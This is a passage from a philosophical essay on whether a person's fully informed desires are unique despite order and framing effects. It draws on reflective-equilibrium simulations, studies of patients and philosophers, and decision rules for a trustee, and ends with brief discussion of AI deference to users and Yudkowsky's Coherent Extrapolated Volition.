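The modus ponens rule favors whatever Ana considers early. A thoughtful person might instead keep her disposition toward a new proposition and revise the earlier judgments that conflict with it. Gold and List mention this alternative, the modus tollens rule.

On its own, this only moves the advantage from early judgments to late ones, so the order still matters. Suppose an informed Ana keeps believing that she would help the most people as a surgeon, because it is a fact. If the judgment that she shouldn't be a surgeon comes last, she keeps it and gives up the principle about helping the most people. If the principle comes last, she keeps the principle and decides to be a surgeon.

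She would do better to wait until she had considered everything and then give up whatever she held least firmly. If she would rate her confidence in the principle at 6 and her reluctance to be a surgeon at 3, she would give up the reluctance, whichever she had considered first. A rule that depends only on which judgments she is disposed to make, and how firmly, can't depend on the order in which she considered them.

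This is a strong reply to anyone who takes Gold and List's theorem to cover every careful thinker, since the theorem assumes that the thinker never reopens a question. But the theorist would have to establish two things. Ana's two judgments must differ in firmness, because otherwise the rule doesn't determine which one she should give up. Their firmness must also not depend on the order in which she learns things. If a month in a hospital would make her more confident in the principle, and a month in a conservatory would make her more reluctant to be a surgeon, the order could still affect which judgment she gives up by changing how firmly she holds each one.

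### How often reflection has a single end point

*Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025) describes a philosophical method in which a person starts with some views on a subject, tries to organize them into a theory, and then adjusts the views and the theory to each other until they fit. Critics have long objected that people could use this method properly and reach different results.

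Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the method into a computer model. The model contains a fixed list of sentences and the logical relations between them. A simulated person begins by accepting some of the sentences, and a score measures how good any combination of views and theory is:

score = *a* × account + *s* × systematicity + *f* × faithfulness

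Account measures how well the theory matches the person's current views. Systematicity is higher when more sentences follow from fewer principles. Faithfulness measures how much of her original views the person has kept. The weights *a*, *s* and *f* add up to 1. The person chooses the theory that scores best given her views, then the views that score best given that theory, and so on until neither changes. No step lowers the score and there are finitely many combinations, so the process always ends.

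The process can have more than one possible end. In one example, the person starts with five views and can choose between two principles that contradict each other. Each principle implies three of her views and conflicts with one, and the arrangement is symmetrical, so the program breaks the tie at random. She ends with one principle or the other depending on the result, and both end points have the highest possible score. By the model's standards, then, it is indeterminate which principle she should adopt.

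In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Freivogel (2023) ran the model on 26,000 randomly generated set-ups, each with seven sentences and their negations. In 13,621 of them, the process reached at least one full equilibrium, where the score is as high as possible and the theory implies exactly the views that the person holds. Of these, 10,440 (77 percent) had only one full equilibrium. In the other 23 percent, the same starting views, background and standards could lead to two or more full equilibria.

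Freivogel also compared pairs of simulated people who had different starting views but the same background. In 2,444 pairs, each person had exactly one full equilibrium, and the two reached the same one in 648 pairs, or 27 percent. The difference between 77 and 27 percent supports the idea that agreement within one person is easier than agreement between people. But the 27 percent figure is also relevant to Ana alone if her desires at nineteen fit more than one description, as Williams's view allows. It probably understates how often those descriptions would lead to the same equilibrium, since two fair descriptions of Ana would have more in common than two random sets of views.

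The model also gives some support to the partial agreement that the unanimity rule relies on. Freivogel started simulated people from every possible set of views in 30 different backgrounds. In a typical background, 870 sets of starting views led to a full equilibrium, but they led to only 22 different equilibria. A single starting point led to equilibria that disagreed about everything in only 8 of 30,879 cases. Across all starting points, however, every sentence was accepted in one equilibrium and rejected in another, so people who started with different views could end up disagreeing about any of them.

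These figures are limited evidence about the effects of order, because the simulated person compares all the possible theories, or all the possible sets of views, in a single step and never takes sentences one at a time. Random choices between equally good options are the only source of path dependence. The sentences also have no content, so 23 percent isn't an estimate of how often real people's informed desires would differ. Freivogel expects a unique result to be even harder to achieve outside the model, where there are many more sentences and no exact scores. The proportion with a single equilibrium stayed between 77 and 83 percent under five choices of weights. But Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested four versions of the model more widely and found that the results depended so much on details such as the weights and the number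 of sentences that they could draw no general conclusion about the model's performance.

Another simulation, in Baumgaertner and Lassiter's *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (2023), is closer to Ana's situation because its cases arrive one at a time. Each case is a string of yes-or-no features, and a person's rule consists of a central case and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. When a person's intuition about a new case conflicts with their rule, they can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the central case or change the limit.

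Suppose her central case is YYYN and her rule covers cases that differ from it in at most one feature. She then meets NYYY, which differs in two features but feels to her like a case the rule ought to cover. She can bring it under the rule by moving the center to either NYYN or YYYY. If she later meets NNYN and has no intuition about it, she will accept it if she chose NYYN and reject it if she chose YYYY. She never reopens a case once she has accepted or rejected it, so a small early choice limits all her later ones.

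Baumgaertner and Lassiter compared groups of ten such people. When the members of a group started with different rules, they reached close to ten different equilibria on average. People who started with the same rule and the same intuitions, whom we can think of as copies of one person on different routes, could still diverge. They diverged more when they had intuitions about more cases, because each conflict gave them another choice. Small random differences in how they handled conflicts were enough to separate them even when they met the cases in the same order, and meeting the cases in different orders made them diverge further.

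As with Gold and List's theorem, much of this depends on the ban on reopening earlier judgments. Baumgaertner and Lassiter adopted it to ensure that each person would reach an equilibrium. They point out that a process guaranteed to end may preserve the effects of early choices, while a more flexible one may never end. A full-information theorist faces the same trade-off. Letting Ana reconsider everything as often as she likes could free her from the influence of her first lessons, but she might then never reach a final ranking for the theory to use.

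## Order effects in informed, expert and reflective people

We can't learn from formal models whether the advantage of Ana's early lessons would fade or last, because that depends on how real people respond to what they learn. Psychologists have repeatedly shown that the order and wording of information can change people's choices. Most of these results don't count against full-information theories, because the participants knew little about the subject and answered quickly.

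### Which effects would count

An order effect counts against uniqueness only if it persists when people have all the items, have paid attention to them, and have noticed that another order would have led them to another answer. Someone who has read only half a leaflet, or skimmed the second half, hasn't completed the procedure. A person who doesn't realize that the order influenced her lacks a fact about herself that a fully informed person would have, and learning it might change her mind.

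Many experiments ask for answers too early, before people have seen all the items. Horne and Livengood, in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, call what these experiments measure updating effects. They distinguish these from ordering effects in the strict sense, which researchers measure after people have seen everything. An updating effect may be reasonable. Ana, for example, was responding sensibly to half of the evidence when she preferred surgery after the dexterity test alone and music after the trial week alone.

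People also change their answers from one day to the next for no obvious reason. If a patient accepts a drug on Monday after reading about its benefits first, then refuses it on Friday after reading about its risks first, she might have changed her mind anyway. Researchers can account for this by randomly assigning people to the two orders and comparing large groups, or by measuring how often people change their answers when the order stays the same.

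### Patients choosing a treatment

In *Presenting risks and benefits to patients* (2002), Bergus and Levin studied 685 patients, aged 18 to 70, in the waiting rooms of an academic health center. Each patient read a brochure about one of three treatments for disease of the carotid arteries, which supply the brain. Half of the brochures gave the benefits first, and half gave the risks first. Patients then rated the treatment from 0 to 100 and said whether they would consent to it.

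The order mattered for aspirin, which had low risks and low benefits. Ratings fell by 10.9 points among patients who read about the risks last, compared with 5.2 points among those who read about them first. Patients who read about the risks last also had more than twice the odds of refusing the treatment. The other two treatments were high-risk operations, and Bergus and Levin found no order effect for either, though with about 230 patients per treatment they could have missed a small one. When the order influenced patients, they also reported that the risks had less influence on their decision, so they may not have noticed what was affecting them.

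Ubel, Smith and colleagues (2010), in *Testing whether decision aids introduce cognitive biases*, found an order effect among 663 women at high risk of breast cancer. The women read about tamoxifen, a drug that can prevent a first case of the disease. Those who read about its risks first and its benefits last thought more favorably of it than those who read about the benefits first. But the difference disappeared among women who also received information about competing health risks.

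Defenders of convergence would expect this result, since adding relevant information removed the effect. An earlier conference report, apparently of the same trial, helps to explain it. Fagerlin, Smith and colleagues (2006), in *Decision Aid Design Decisions Had Significant Impact on Patients' Knowledge*, reported that women who read about the risks last thought side effects were more common and worried more about them. Both groups had read the same figures, so at least one had come away with a wrong impression. Full information would correct a mistake like that, as it would correct Lonnie's mistake about milk.

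As with Ana's two groups of students, though, the equal averages in the tamoxifen study don't show that the order had stopped affecting individual women.

Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2010), in *The Effect of How Outcomes Are Framed on Decisions*, came closer to testing people who had all the items. They recruited 1,528 participants through a Norwegian television program and asked them to imagine being a 40-year-old man with high blood pressure. One group read how many men in 1,000 would escape cardiovascular disease over ten years: 930 without medication and 944 with it. Another group read how many would get the disease, 70 without medication and 56 with it. A third group read yearly figures (7 without medication and 5 or 6 with it), and a fourth read nothing. Everyone decided whether to take the medication. They then saw all three versions in random order, with more detail about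 high blood pressure, and decided again.

| What the group saw first | Would take medication, first decision | Would take medication, second decision |
|---|---|---|
| Number who escape disease over ten years | 55.9% | 39.7% |
| Number who get the disease over ten years | 66.4% | 45.8% |
| Number who get the disease each year | 62.8% | 48.9% |
| Nothing | 80.3% | 52.6% |

More information narrowed the gap between the highest and lowest groups from about 24 percentage points to 13, but what people had seen first still made a difference (p = 0.004). Chance aside, it determined the final decision of at least 13 in every 100 people. Among the three groups that started with figures, the gap hardly shrank, from 10.5 points to 9.2. A chi-square test on the published counts suggests that chance alone would produce a gap that large about 4 times in 100.

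Participants had also said at the start how much they cared about avoiding cardiovascular disease, side effects and inconvenience. Carling and colleagues combined these ratings into a score that predicted the second decision. A person a quarter of the way up the scores had a 39.7 percent chance of choosing the medication, compared with 52.5 percent for a person three quarters of the way up. So people did bring something stable to the decision, as defenders of convergence say. But this difference is also about 13 percentage points, no larger than the one between the groups.

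Carling and colleagues suggest that people may be reluctant to change a decision they have already made. If that explains the remaining gap, a full-information theorist could reasonably exclude any procedure that asks for a decision before the person has all the information. The participants were also choosing for an imaginary man, and 54 percent of those who started the study didn't finish it. Those who finished had received all the items, but nobody checked how carefully they had read them, and they had no reason to suspect that a different first page might have changed their answer.

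### Philosophers and runaway trolleys

Experts might be less susceptible to order effects. The best-known test uses two versions of a case in which a runaway trolley will kill five people. In Switch, someone can divert the trolley onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person instead. In Push, someone can stop it by pushing a person in front of it. Ordinary people's judgments about these cases depend on which they see first, but many philosophers have doubted that the same is true of trained philosophers. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls this view the "expertise defense".

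Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, compared professional philosophers with other academics and with people outside universities. Participants rated pushing one person in front of a runaway trolley to save five (Push) and diverting the trolley so that it kills one person instead of five (Switch). Seventy-three percent of the philosophers rated the two actions as equally good or bad when Push came first, but only 54 percent did when Switch came first. People who have just condemned pushing tend to judge switching more harshly to match, while the order affects their opinion of pushing less. The order effect was about as large for philosophers as for the other two groups.

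The order also seemed to affect whether philosophers endorsed a general principle, the doctrine of double effect, which says that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. Of the philosophers who saw Switch first, 62 percent later endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 percent of those who saw Push first. This is more worrying for a full-information theorist than a shift in one rating, because people use principles to judge later cases.

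In a 2015 follow-up study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to eliminate the effects. They tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and to think about how they would respond to different versions or descriptions of each case. These participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others on the trolley cases, with a median of 98 seconds on the first case compared with 49.

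The order effects remained. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), the average rating of Switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. Among all participants, 45 percent rated Push and Switch the same when Push came first, and 24 percent when Switch came first. Reflection made people less likely to rate the cases the same (39 percent compared with 54 percent), but it didn't reduce the order effects.

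Expertise did not reduce the order effect either. Order influenced philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about the trolley problem at least as much as it influenced the others. Among professors who specialized in ethics, 26 percent rated the cases the same when Switch came first and 56 percent when it came second. The gap was only 10 points for the other philosophers, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman made many such comparisons, so the difference between specialists and others could be due to chance.

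People rated the first case before they had seen the second, so part of the gap is an updating effect in Horne and Livengood's sense. Someone who rated Switch leniently and then saw Push might have wanted to change her first answer. The question about the doctrine of double effect is a better test, because everyone answered it after seeing both cases, but the earlier result on that question did not replicate. In the follow-up, 59 percent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62 percent after seeing it second, a difference that chance could easily explain. Schwitzgebel and Cushman still expect that enough expertise would protect people from order effects, though they haven't found the level at which it does. They doubt that order would sway someone like Judith Jarvis Thomson, who made the trolley problem famous.

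The follow-up also included versions of the disease problem. Among philosophers, 79 percent chose the risky program when they read about deaths, compared with 32 percent when they read about lives saved. Each participant then saw a similar problem with the opposite wording, and the answers were closer to an even split. One explanation is that people noticed the similarity and tried to be consistent with their first answer. If so, they became less sensitive to the wording but more sensitive to the order, because the first problem influenced their answers to both. People who notice a conflict are still influenced by order if they resolve it in favor of their first answer, as they do under Gold and List's modus ponens rule.

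Horne and Livengood think that if order effects discredited moral judgments, they would also discredit perception, which shows order effects too. Hardly anyone concludes from these effects that we should stop trusting our eyes. This is a good reply for someone who thinks that moral judgments, like perceptions, are correct or incorrect depending on independent facts, since a method can be worth trusting even if it sometimes gets those facts wrong. But full-information theorists can't use it to defend informed desires, because they recognize no such independent facts about a person's good.

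### What a choice of words gives away

The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie have questioned whether two wordings of the same fact give people the same information. Someone who calls a glass half empty has often seen it fuller, so a listener can learn more from the phrase than how much water there is. If Ana's tutor tells her that one in ten surgical trainees fails, rather than that nine in ten qualify, Ana might reasonably infer that the tutor considers this a high failure rate or is worried about her in particular.

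When the wording carries a hint of this kind, the two versions give Ana different facts, so she isn't being irrational if she responds to the hint. A full-information theorist can then say that she needs to know why the tutor chose those words. If she learned that the tutor chose them by tossing a coin, she would know there was no hint, and the two versions should affect her alike.

The psychologist David Mandel has given a similar explanation of the disease problem. He suggests that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, it makes sense to prefer the safe program in the first case and the risky one in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that this explanation doesn't fit their results. The effect of the wording depended on which problem came first, and experts on framing effects were no less affected than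 others, though they presumably knew that the numbers were exact.

Hints in the wording can't easily explain the second decisions in the Norwegian trial either, because everyone had seen every version by then. The patients who read about aspirin and tamoxifen gave more weight to what came last. If they had taken the order itself as a hint, we would expect them to give more weight to what came first, since people often put the most important point first.

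Sher and McKenzie's point shows that researchers can't assume a framing effect is a mistake, or that it would survive if people knew more. But it doesn't explain all the framing effects researchers have found, and those effects have held up better than some other findings about unstable judgments. According to The Experimental Philosophy Blog, research on framing still looks very solid, while research on priming, in which a barely noticeable cue is supposed to change behavior, has had a series of failed replications.

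### Choosing, pricing and arbitrary numbers

How researchers ask for a preference can matter too. In the 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic studied people who chose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over a bet with a small chance of a large prize, but then put a higher price on the bet they had turned down, a pattern psychologists call a preference reversal. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues ran six studies with 719 participants in total and found that moral judgments can reverse in a similar way, since which of two actions people considered morally better could depend on how they had to evaluate them.

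For Ana, this would mean ranking surgery above music when she chooses between them, but music above surgery when she scores each out of 100. She could do this even if she knew everything about both careers, because the difference comes from the task. A theorist who defines her informed ranking by her choices would put surgery first, and one who defines it by her scores would put music first. Learning about the reversal might lead her to settle on one ranking, but she still wouldn't know from this which one to give up.

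In 2003, the economists Dan Ariely and George Loewenstein and the psychologist Drazen Prelec reported that an arbitrary number could affect what people would pay. They asked students whether they would buy various goods at a price taken from the last two digits of their social security number, then asked the most they would pay for each. Students with higher numbers tended to offer more. Their first answer may have been arbitrary, but their offers for different goods were fairly consistent with one another.

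On its own, this result is weak evidence about informed people, because anyone who realized that the digits had influenced her would presumably want to discount them. But it shows why consistency isn't good evidence of a stable underlying preference. Each of Ana's informed selves could rank every career sensibly relative to the others even if an accident had set the starting point of the ranking.

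### The same people on different days

Comparing two groups shows that order or wording matters to some people, but not which people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that such comparisons alone can't give an accurate estimate of how common framing effects are. They tested four kinds of moral framing effect by giving the same people both versions, and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

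Someone who is given both versions might have changed her mind anyway. To provide a baseline, *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) asked 288 people whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five in each of six dilemmas, and asked again about a week later, with the dilemmas in the same order. About half of the ratings changed. In 14 percent of cases on average, the change was large enough to count as a different judgment, such as no longer thinking that the person should act.

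Few of these changes seem to have come from learning or reflection. According to Rehren's 2022 summary, which has the same title, most didn't last when participants judged the dilemmas a third time. Participants who scored higher on tests of reflective and open-minded thinking changed their ratings as often as the others. Only a small proportion of the changes came from participants who said they had changed their mind after thinking more about a dilemma or discussing it.

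Researchers who study how to train AI systems on people's moral judgments have asked the same people the same questions repeatedly. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. One study had 30 participants and another had 82. Some pairs of patients were repeated with their left-right positions swapped and their details reordered. In the larger study, people gave their usual answer about 99 percent of the time for uncontroversial pairs, but only 86 to 88 percent of the time for controversial ones. Two randomly chosen answers by the same person to the same controversial pair would therefore differ a little less than one time in five.

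That is only slightly more than the 14 percent Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found when they kept the order the same. The two sets of studies used different cases and scales, so we can't subtract one figure from the other. But we see no sign in the comparison that reordering the details added much to the ordinary variation in people's answers.

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the kidney study with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, and more often when the choice was difficult.

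If someone chooses the same patient nine times in ten, a full-information theorist could reasonably treat that choice as her real view and dismiss the other answers as slips. But Keswani and colleagues found changes that look like more than slips. They built a statistical model of how each person decided in each session, and a person's models were less similar when the sessions were further apart. If people had only been making random errors around a fixed view, the time between sessions shouldn't have mattered. Some participants seemed to simplify their decisions as the study went on by considering fewer of the patients' details. For others, the changes looked random.

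This simplification is relevant to Brandt's requirement of repetition. Each participant had judged 300 pairs of patients by the end of five sessions, and this repetition led some people to consider less. They might have worked out what mattered to them, or they might have been tired. Which explanation is right matters a great deal to Brandt's theory, but Keswani and colleagues point out that people's choices alone are a poor guide to why their preferences change.

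### How far these people are from full information

No experiment can make anyone fully informed, since nobody could take in all the relevant facts. Researchers can control the order in which participants see cases during a few minutes of a study, but not the order in which they learned everything before it. A philosopher who takes part has already had decades of education, so even if the order of two trolley cases doesn't affect her judgments, the order of her first two seminars might. Any order effect the study does find might also be gone a week later.

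The experiments also concern different attitudes from those in Ana's case. Patients who disagree about a blood pressure drug mostly share the goal of staying healthy without too much trouble, although they may weigh health and trouble differently. People who judge trolley cases are saying what someone else should do, not what they want for themselves. None of these experiments tests whether the order in which a person learns things can give them a lasting love of surgery instead of music.

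The evidence is mixed on whether order effects shrink as people get closer to the conditions that the theories describe. Extra information removed the average effect for tamoxifen and roughly halved the largest gap in the Norwegian trial. But the gap between the three Norwegian groups that started with figures barely changed, and neither expertise nor a minute or two of reflection made a detectable difference to the philosophers' order effects. So the idea that order effects always fade with more information and reflection isn't well supported, although the studies added little of either compared with what the theories require.

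The kidney studies give some reason to expect more agreement on easy comparisons than on difficult ones. If people almost never change their minds about an uncontroversial pair over two weeks, they would probably give the same answer by most routes to full information. Ana's preference for either surgery or music over a life of constant pain is probably at least as stable. Her choice between surgery and music is more like the controversial pairs, where people's answers vary even when no one tries to influence them.

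Carling and colleagues could fairly easily have made the Norwegian trial a stronger test by telling participants how the other groups had decided, explaining that the first page seemed to have made the difference, and asking everyone to decide again. If the 13-point gap had then closed, the main problem would have been that participants hadn't noticed the influence. If the gap had remained among people who understood the figures and knew about the influence, it would have been the kind of order effect that counts against uniqueness, at least for that decision.

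## Acting for someone whose informed selves disagree

Doctors and trustees often have to choose for other people without knowing whether the effects of order would fade. Suppose Ana's aunt has left money for her training. The trustee must pay a college by Friday and can't reach Ana, who is at sea, but he knows how her three informed selves rank the careers. All three put the clerk's job last. The surgery-first Ana prefers surgery to music by 20 points, the alternating Ana prefers surgery by 4, and the music-first Ana prefers music to surgery by 10.

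### Choosing once

The trustee could choose any option that isn't determinately worse than another. This permissive rule needs only the rankings. It excludes the clerk's job and lets him pay for Ana to study either surgery or music, so he can decide between them on other grounds, such as which college would refund the fees if she changed her mind. A doctor treating an unconscious patient could reason the same way. She could rule out any treatment that every informed version of the patient would rank below the same alternative, then choose the remaining treatment that the hospital can start soonest.

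A trustee who wants a single answer could average the strengths of the three preferences. Surgery then wins by (20 + 4 − 10) ÷ 3, or about 4.7 points. Averaging requires a common scale, and music would win if each of the music-first Ana's points were worth more than 2.4 of the other two's. Averaging also requires weights, and music would win if the music-first procedure had more than about 55 percent of the weight and the other two shared the rest equally.

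Voting needs weights but no common scale. With equal weights, surgery wins by two votes to one, however strongly the music-first Ana objects.

The informed selves could also bargain. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing whatever maximizes the product of everyone's gains over what they would get without an agreement. If Ana would otherwise become a clerk, surgery scores 60 × 35 × 60 = 126,000 and music scores 40 × 45 × 56 = 100,800. Nash's method needs no common scale, because doubling one self's scores doubles both products. But the result depends on what would happen without an agreement. If the selves would otherwise toss a coin between surgery and music, any change in the odds would make one of them worse off, so they would have to keep the coin toss.

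Finally, the trustee could minimize the greatest regret, meaning the most points that any informed self would lose compared with her favorite option. The greatest regret is 10 for surgery and 20 for music, so he chooses surgery. This method needs a common scale but no weights. It can also give odd results, because adding an option that he doesn't choose can change his choice. Suppose Ana could also become a conductor, and her surgery-first, music-first and alternating selves would score conducting at 60, 100 and 60. The greatest regret is then 25 for surgery, 20 for music and 30 for conducting, so he switches from surgery to music.

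Without the conductor's job, averaging, voting, bargaining and minimizing regret all favor surgery. They disagree if the music-first Ana thinks less of surgery:

| Her preference for music over surgery | Average | Vote | Bargain, with the clerk's job as fallback | Least regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | Surgery | Surgery | Surgery | Surgery |
| 23 points | Surgery | Surgery | A lottery with an 88% chance of music | Music |
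| 35 points | Music | Surgery | Music | Music |

The permissive rule allows both careers in every row. Where the other rules disagree, Ana's rankings don't determine which rule the trustee should use. He can still adopt one as a fair policy, as a court might, without claiming that it shows which career is better for her. The policy would be easier to defend in the first row, where the other rules agree.

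### Waiting and asking

The trustee might be able to pay both colleges a deposit and ask Ana when she lands. Suppose he thinks each of her three informed selves is equally likely to answer. Whichever one does will pick her favorite career, which she scores at 90, 85 or 80 depending on the self, for an average of 85. Surgery averages about 81.7 across the three. If the selves' scores are comparable, asking is worth about 3.3 points, and he should ask if the drawbacks of doing so come to less than that.

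Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider an AI assistant that learns what a person wants from her choices and can act, do nothing or let her decide. They prove that if the assistant is unsure what she wants and she always recognizes the better option, letting her decide is always optimal. This may no longer be true if she makes mistakes or if asking her has a downside.

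Benavoli and colleagues also show that a person who has to choose between options she can't compare may choose differently on different days. This makes her look irrational to the assistant, which then has less reason to defer to her. They conclude that the assistant must allow for incomplete preferences. Similarly, if Ana says "surgery" on Monday and "music" on Friday, the trustee shouldn't assume that she is too confused to decide.

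Waiting can also favor one option. If Ana could still start medical school at twenty-five but would be too old for the conservatory, waiting until then would rule out music.

### When the results are uncertain

The permissive rule is harder to apply when the trustee doesn't know what his choice will lead to. Suppose he must pick one of two scholarships, and a coin toss will determine which post Ana gets. Every informed Ana scores a post 2 points higher if it pays better.

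| Scholarship | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First | Surgeon | Musician |
| Second | Better-paid musician | Better-paid surgeon |

The second scholarship offers the same chance of each career as the first, with better pay, and every informed Ana would prefer it. Yet whichever way the coin lands, the results of the two scholarships are unranked. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue against the principle that would permit picking the first for that reason.

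The trustee can avoid this mistake by asking how each informed self would judge the scholarships as a whole. Strangely, though, this method can rank a gamble above an option even when neither outcome of the gamble is determinately better than that option. Suppose Ana could be a music therapist in a hospital, a job her surgery-first, music-first and alternating selves score at 79, 79 and 77. The job is unranked against both surgery and music, but all three selves would prefer a coin toss between surgery and music, because its average scores are 80, 80 and 78.

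*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) defends a principle that rules out such preferences. It proves that this principle conflicts with the standard axiom of Independence if preferences are incomplete over a wide enough range of outcomes. Roughly, Independence requires that adding the same chance of a third outcome to two options shouldn't change which one a person prefers. The paper proposes giving up Independence. A trustee might reasonably keep Independence and toss the coin, since he could justify the toss beforehand to every informed Ana.

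### Two swaps that leave her worse off

The permissive rule can also leave someone worse off when the trustee chooses more than once. Suppose Ana has a well-paid post as a musician. It is unranked against a post as a surgeon, so the trustee may swap it for that one. The surgeon's post is also unranked against a lower-paid musician's post, so he may later make that swap too. Ana would then be a musician again, but on lower pay.

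The philosopher Ruth Chang described a trap of this form in 1997. Broome's student in wartime France ends up in a similar position, but he might have changed his mind. A change of mind can't explain why a trustee makes both swaps while relying on the same three rankings.

He could make only swaps that every informed Ana would welcome. He would then refuse the first swap, but he would also miss some improvements. For example, if Ana started in the ordinary musician's post and could reach the better-paid one only through a surgeon's post, he would refuse the move to the surgeon's post.

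In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson also argues for refusing the first swap, but his reason is that it might leave Ana with something worse than her present post and can't lead to anything determinately better. He doesn't think the second swap is the mistake, because by then the well-paid musician's post is gone and only the remaining options should matter.

But he shows that this kind of caution can also cost Ana money. Suppose she is a musician on full pay, and the trustee knows he will get the following offers one at a time. If he accepts one of the first three, he gets no more offers.

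1. The musician's post with a small pay cut.
2. The musician's post with a larger pay cut.
3. The surgeon's post on full pay.
4. A choice between the musician's post on full pay and the surgeon's post with a small pay cut.

The pay cuts are too small to settle the choice between the careers. The trustee reasons backward from step 4, where he could permissibly choose either post. At step 3 he would therefore accept the surgeon's post on full pay, because refusing might leave Ana a surgeon with a pay cut and couldn't lead to anything determinately better. At step 2 he would be choosing between a musician's post with the larger pay cut and a surgeon's post, and could permissibly choose either. So at step 1 he accepts the small pay cut, because refusing might leave her with the larger one and couldn't lead to anything determinately better. Yet he could have kept her on full pay by refusing the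 first three offers.

Gustafsson concludes that rational preferences can't have gaps. If he is right, the trustee would have to rank surgery against music, perhaps by averaging.

The essay *there are no coherence theorems* proposes never choosing anything worse than an option you have already turned down, a rule that leaves the gaps in place. The trustee may still swap the well-paid musician's post for the surgeon's post, but he may not then swap that for the ordinary musician's post. In the series of four offers, he can refuse the small pay cut, but he must then refuse the larger one. He can accept the surgeon's post at step 3. If he refuses it, he must choose the musician's post on full pay at step 4, so Ana doesn't take a pay cut either way.

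The essay shows that this rule never requires people to act against a preference if their preferences are transitive, they know which offers are coming, and they can reason backward from the later ones. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* reaches a similar result with a rule for choosing among whole plans. Choosing among whole plans suits Ana's case because all three of her informed selves would reject the plan of making both swaps and would rather she had stayed in the well-paid musician's post.

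Gustafsson objects that a lost option is a sunk cost, but this objection seems weaker when someone is acting for another person. Trustees keep records and have to answer for everything they have done, so Ana could fairly ask why hers gave up her extra pay for nothing. The rule needs an exception for surprises, though. If the hospital closed unexpectedly, leaving only the ordinary musician's post and the clerk's job, the rule would forbid both, because both are worse than the post the trustee turned down.

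### Who chooses the order

The trustee might also arrange for Ana to become informed. He could then steer her toward any career that one of her informed selves ranks first, if he could arrange the procedure that produces that self. Of her three procedures, starting with surgery or alternating would lead her to choose surgery, and starting with music would lead her to choose music. He couldn't lead her to the clerk's job unless he could also have her study that job first. If all her informed selves agreed, controlling the order would give him no power over her final choice.

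This is a problem for the advice to wait and ask. If the trustee pays for a summer in a hospital before asking Ana what she wants, he may already have determined her answer, as the hospital's recruiter hoped to do. Her approval afterward wouldn't show that he had acted fairly.

A rule against deception wouldn't prevent this. Even an honest doctor has to mention either the benefits or the risks first, and in the aspirin trial the order affected whether patients consented.

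The trustee could give up his control by drawing lots among the procedures, but whoever listed them would still control the odds. With three equally likely procedures, Ana would have a two-thirds chance of choosing surgery, and adding a second course that led her to music would make the odds even. Even alternating between the subjects isn't neutral, since it leads her to surgery. It might be safer to have someone with nothing to gain choose the order, and to tell Ana how the other orders would probably have affected her.

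### A design for all of humanity

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, considered a much larger version of the trustee's problem. He proposed that an AI far more intelligent than people should predict what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had "grown up farther together" and were more like the people they wished they were. The AI would then act on the wishes that agreed.

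Yudkowsky introduces the idea with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Fred's "volition" is to have box B. This case is as easy as Lonnie's, but asking Fred how to program an AI is much harder. Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers. He would need years of education to answer, and Yudkowsky expects different possible Freds to end up writing different programs.

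Yudkowsky defines three terms for such difficulties. Spread is how unpredictable or random a person's extrapolated volition is, as when someone has a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would want a banana only if they didn't get one. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated volition to the present person. Ana's choice has spread if nobody can predict which subject she will study first. Bykvist's bachelor, who wants to be married but would want to be single if he married, shows muddle.

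Coherence is strong agreement among many people's extrapolated volitions, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. It differs from a majority vote because a weak and muddled preference held by 60 percent of humanity might not outweigh a strong, clear one held by 10 percent.

Where the future depends on decisions that people haven't yet made, the AI should leave the options open, because otherwise it would be making those decisions for them. If spread and muddle are too great, it should ask a programmer, suspend itself or shut down safely rather than guess. In Ana's case, it might stop someone from closing both the medical school and the conservatory, but it wouldn't choose between them.

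The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a good reason to stop people from destroying all the cheesecakes, but not to make people fill their lives with cheesecake.

Before publishing the plan, he stopped treating the rules about agreement and influence as a fixed part of the design. He worried that if changing the AI's rules required too much agreement, humanity might be stuck with whatever the programmers had started with. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, still has the AI act only to the extent that most people's extrapolated wishes would predictably agree.

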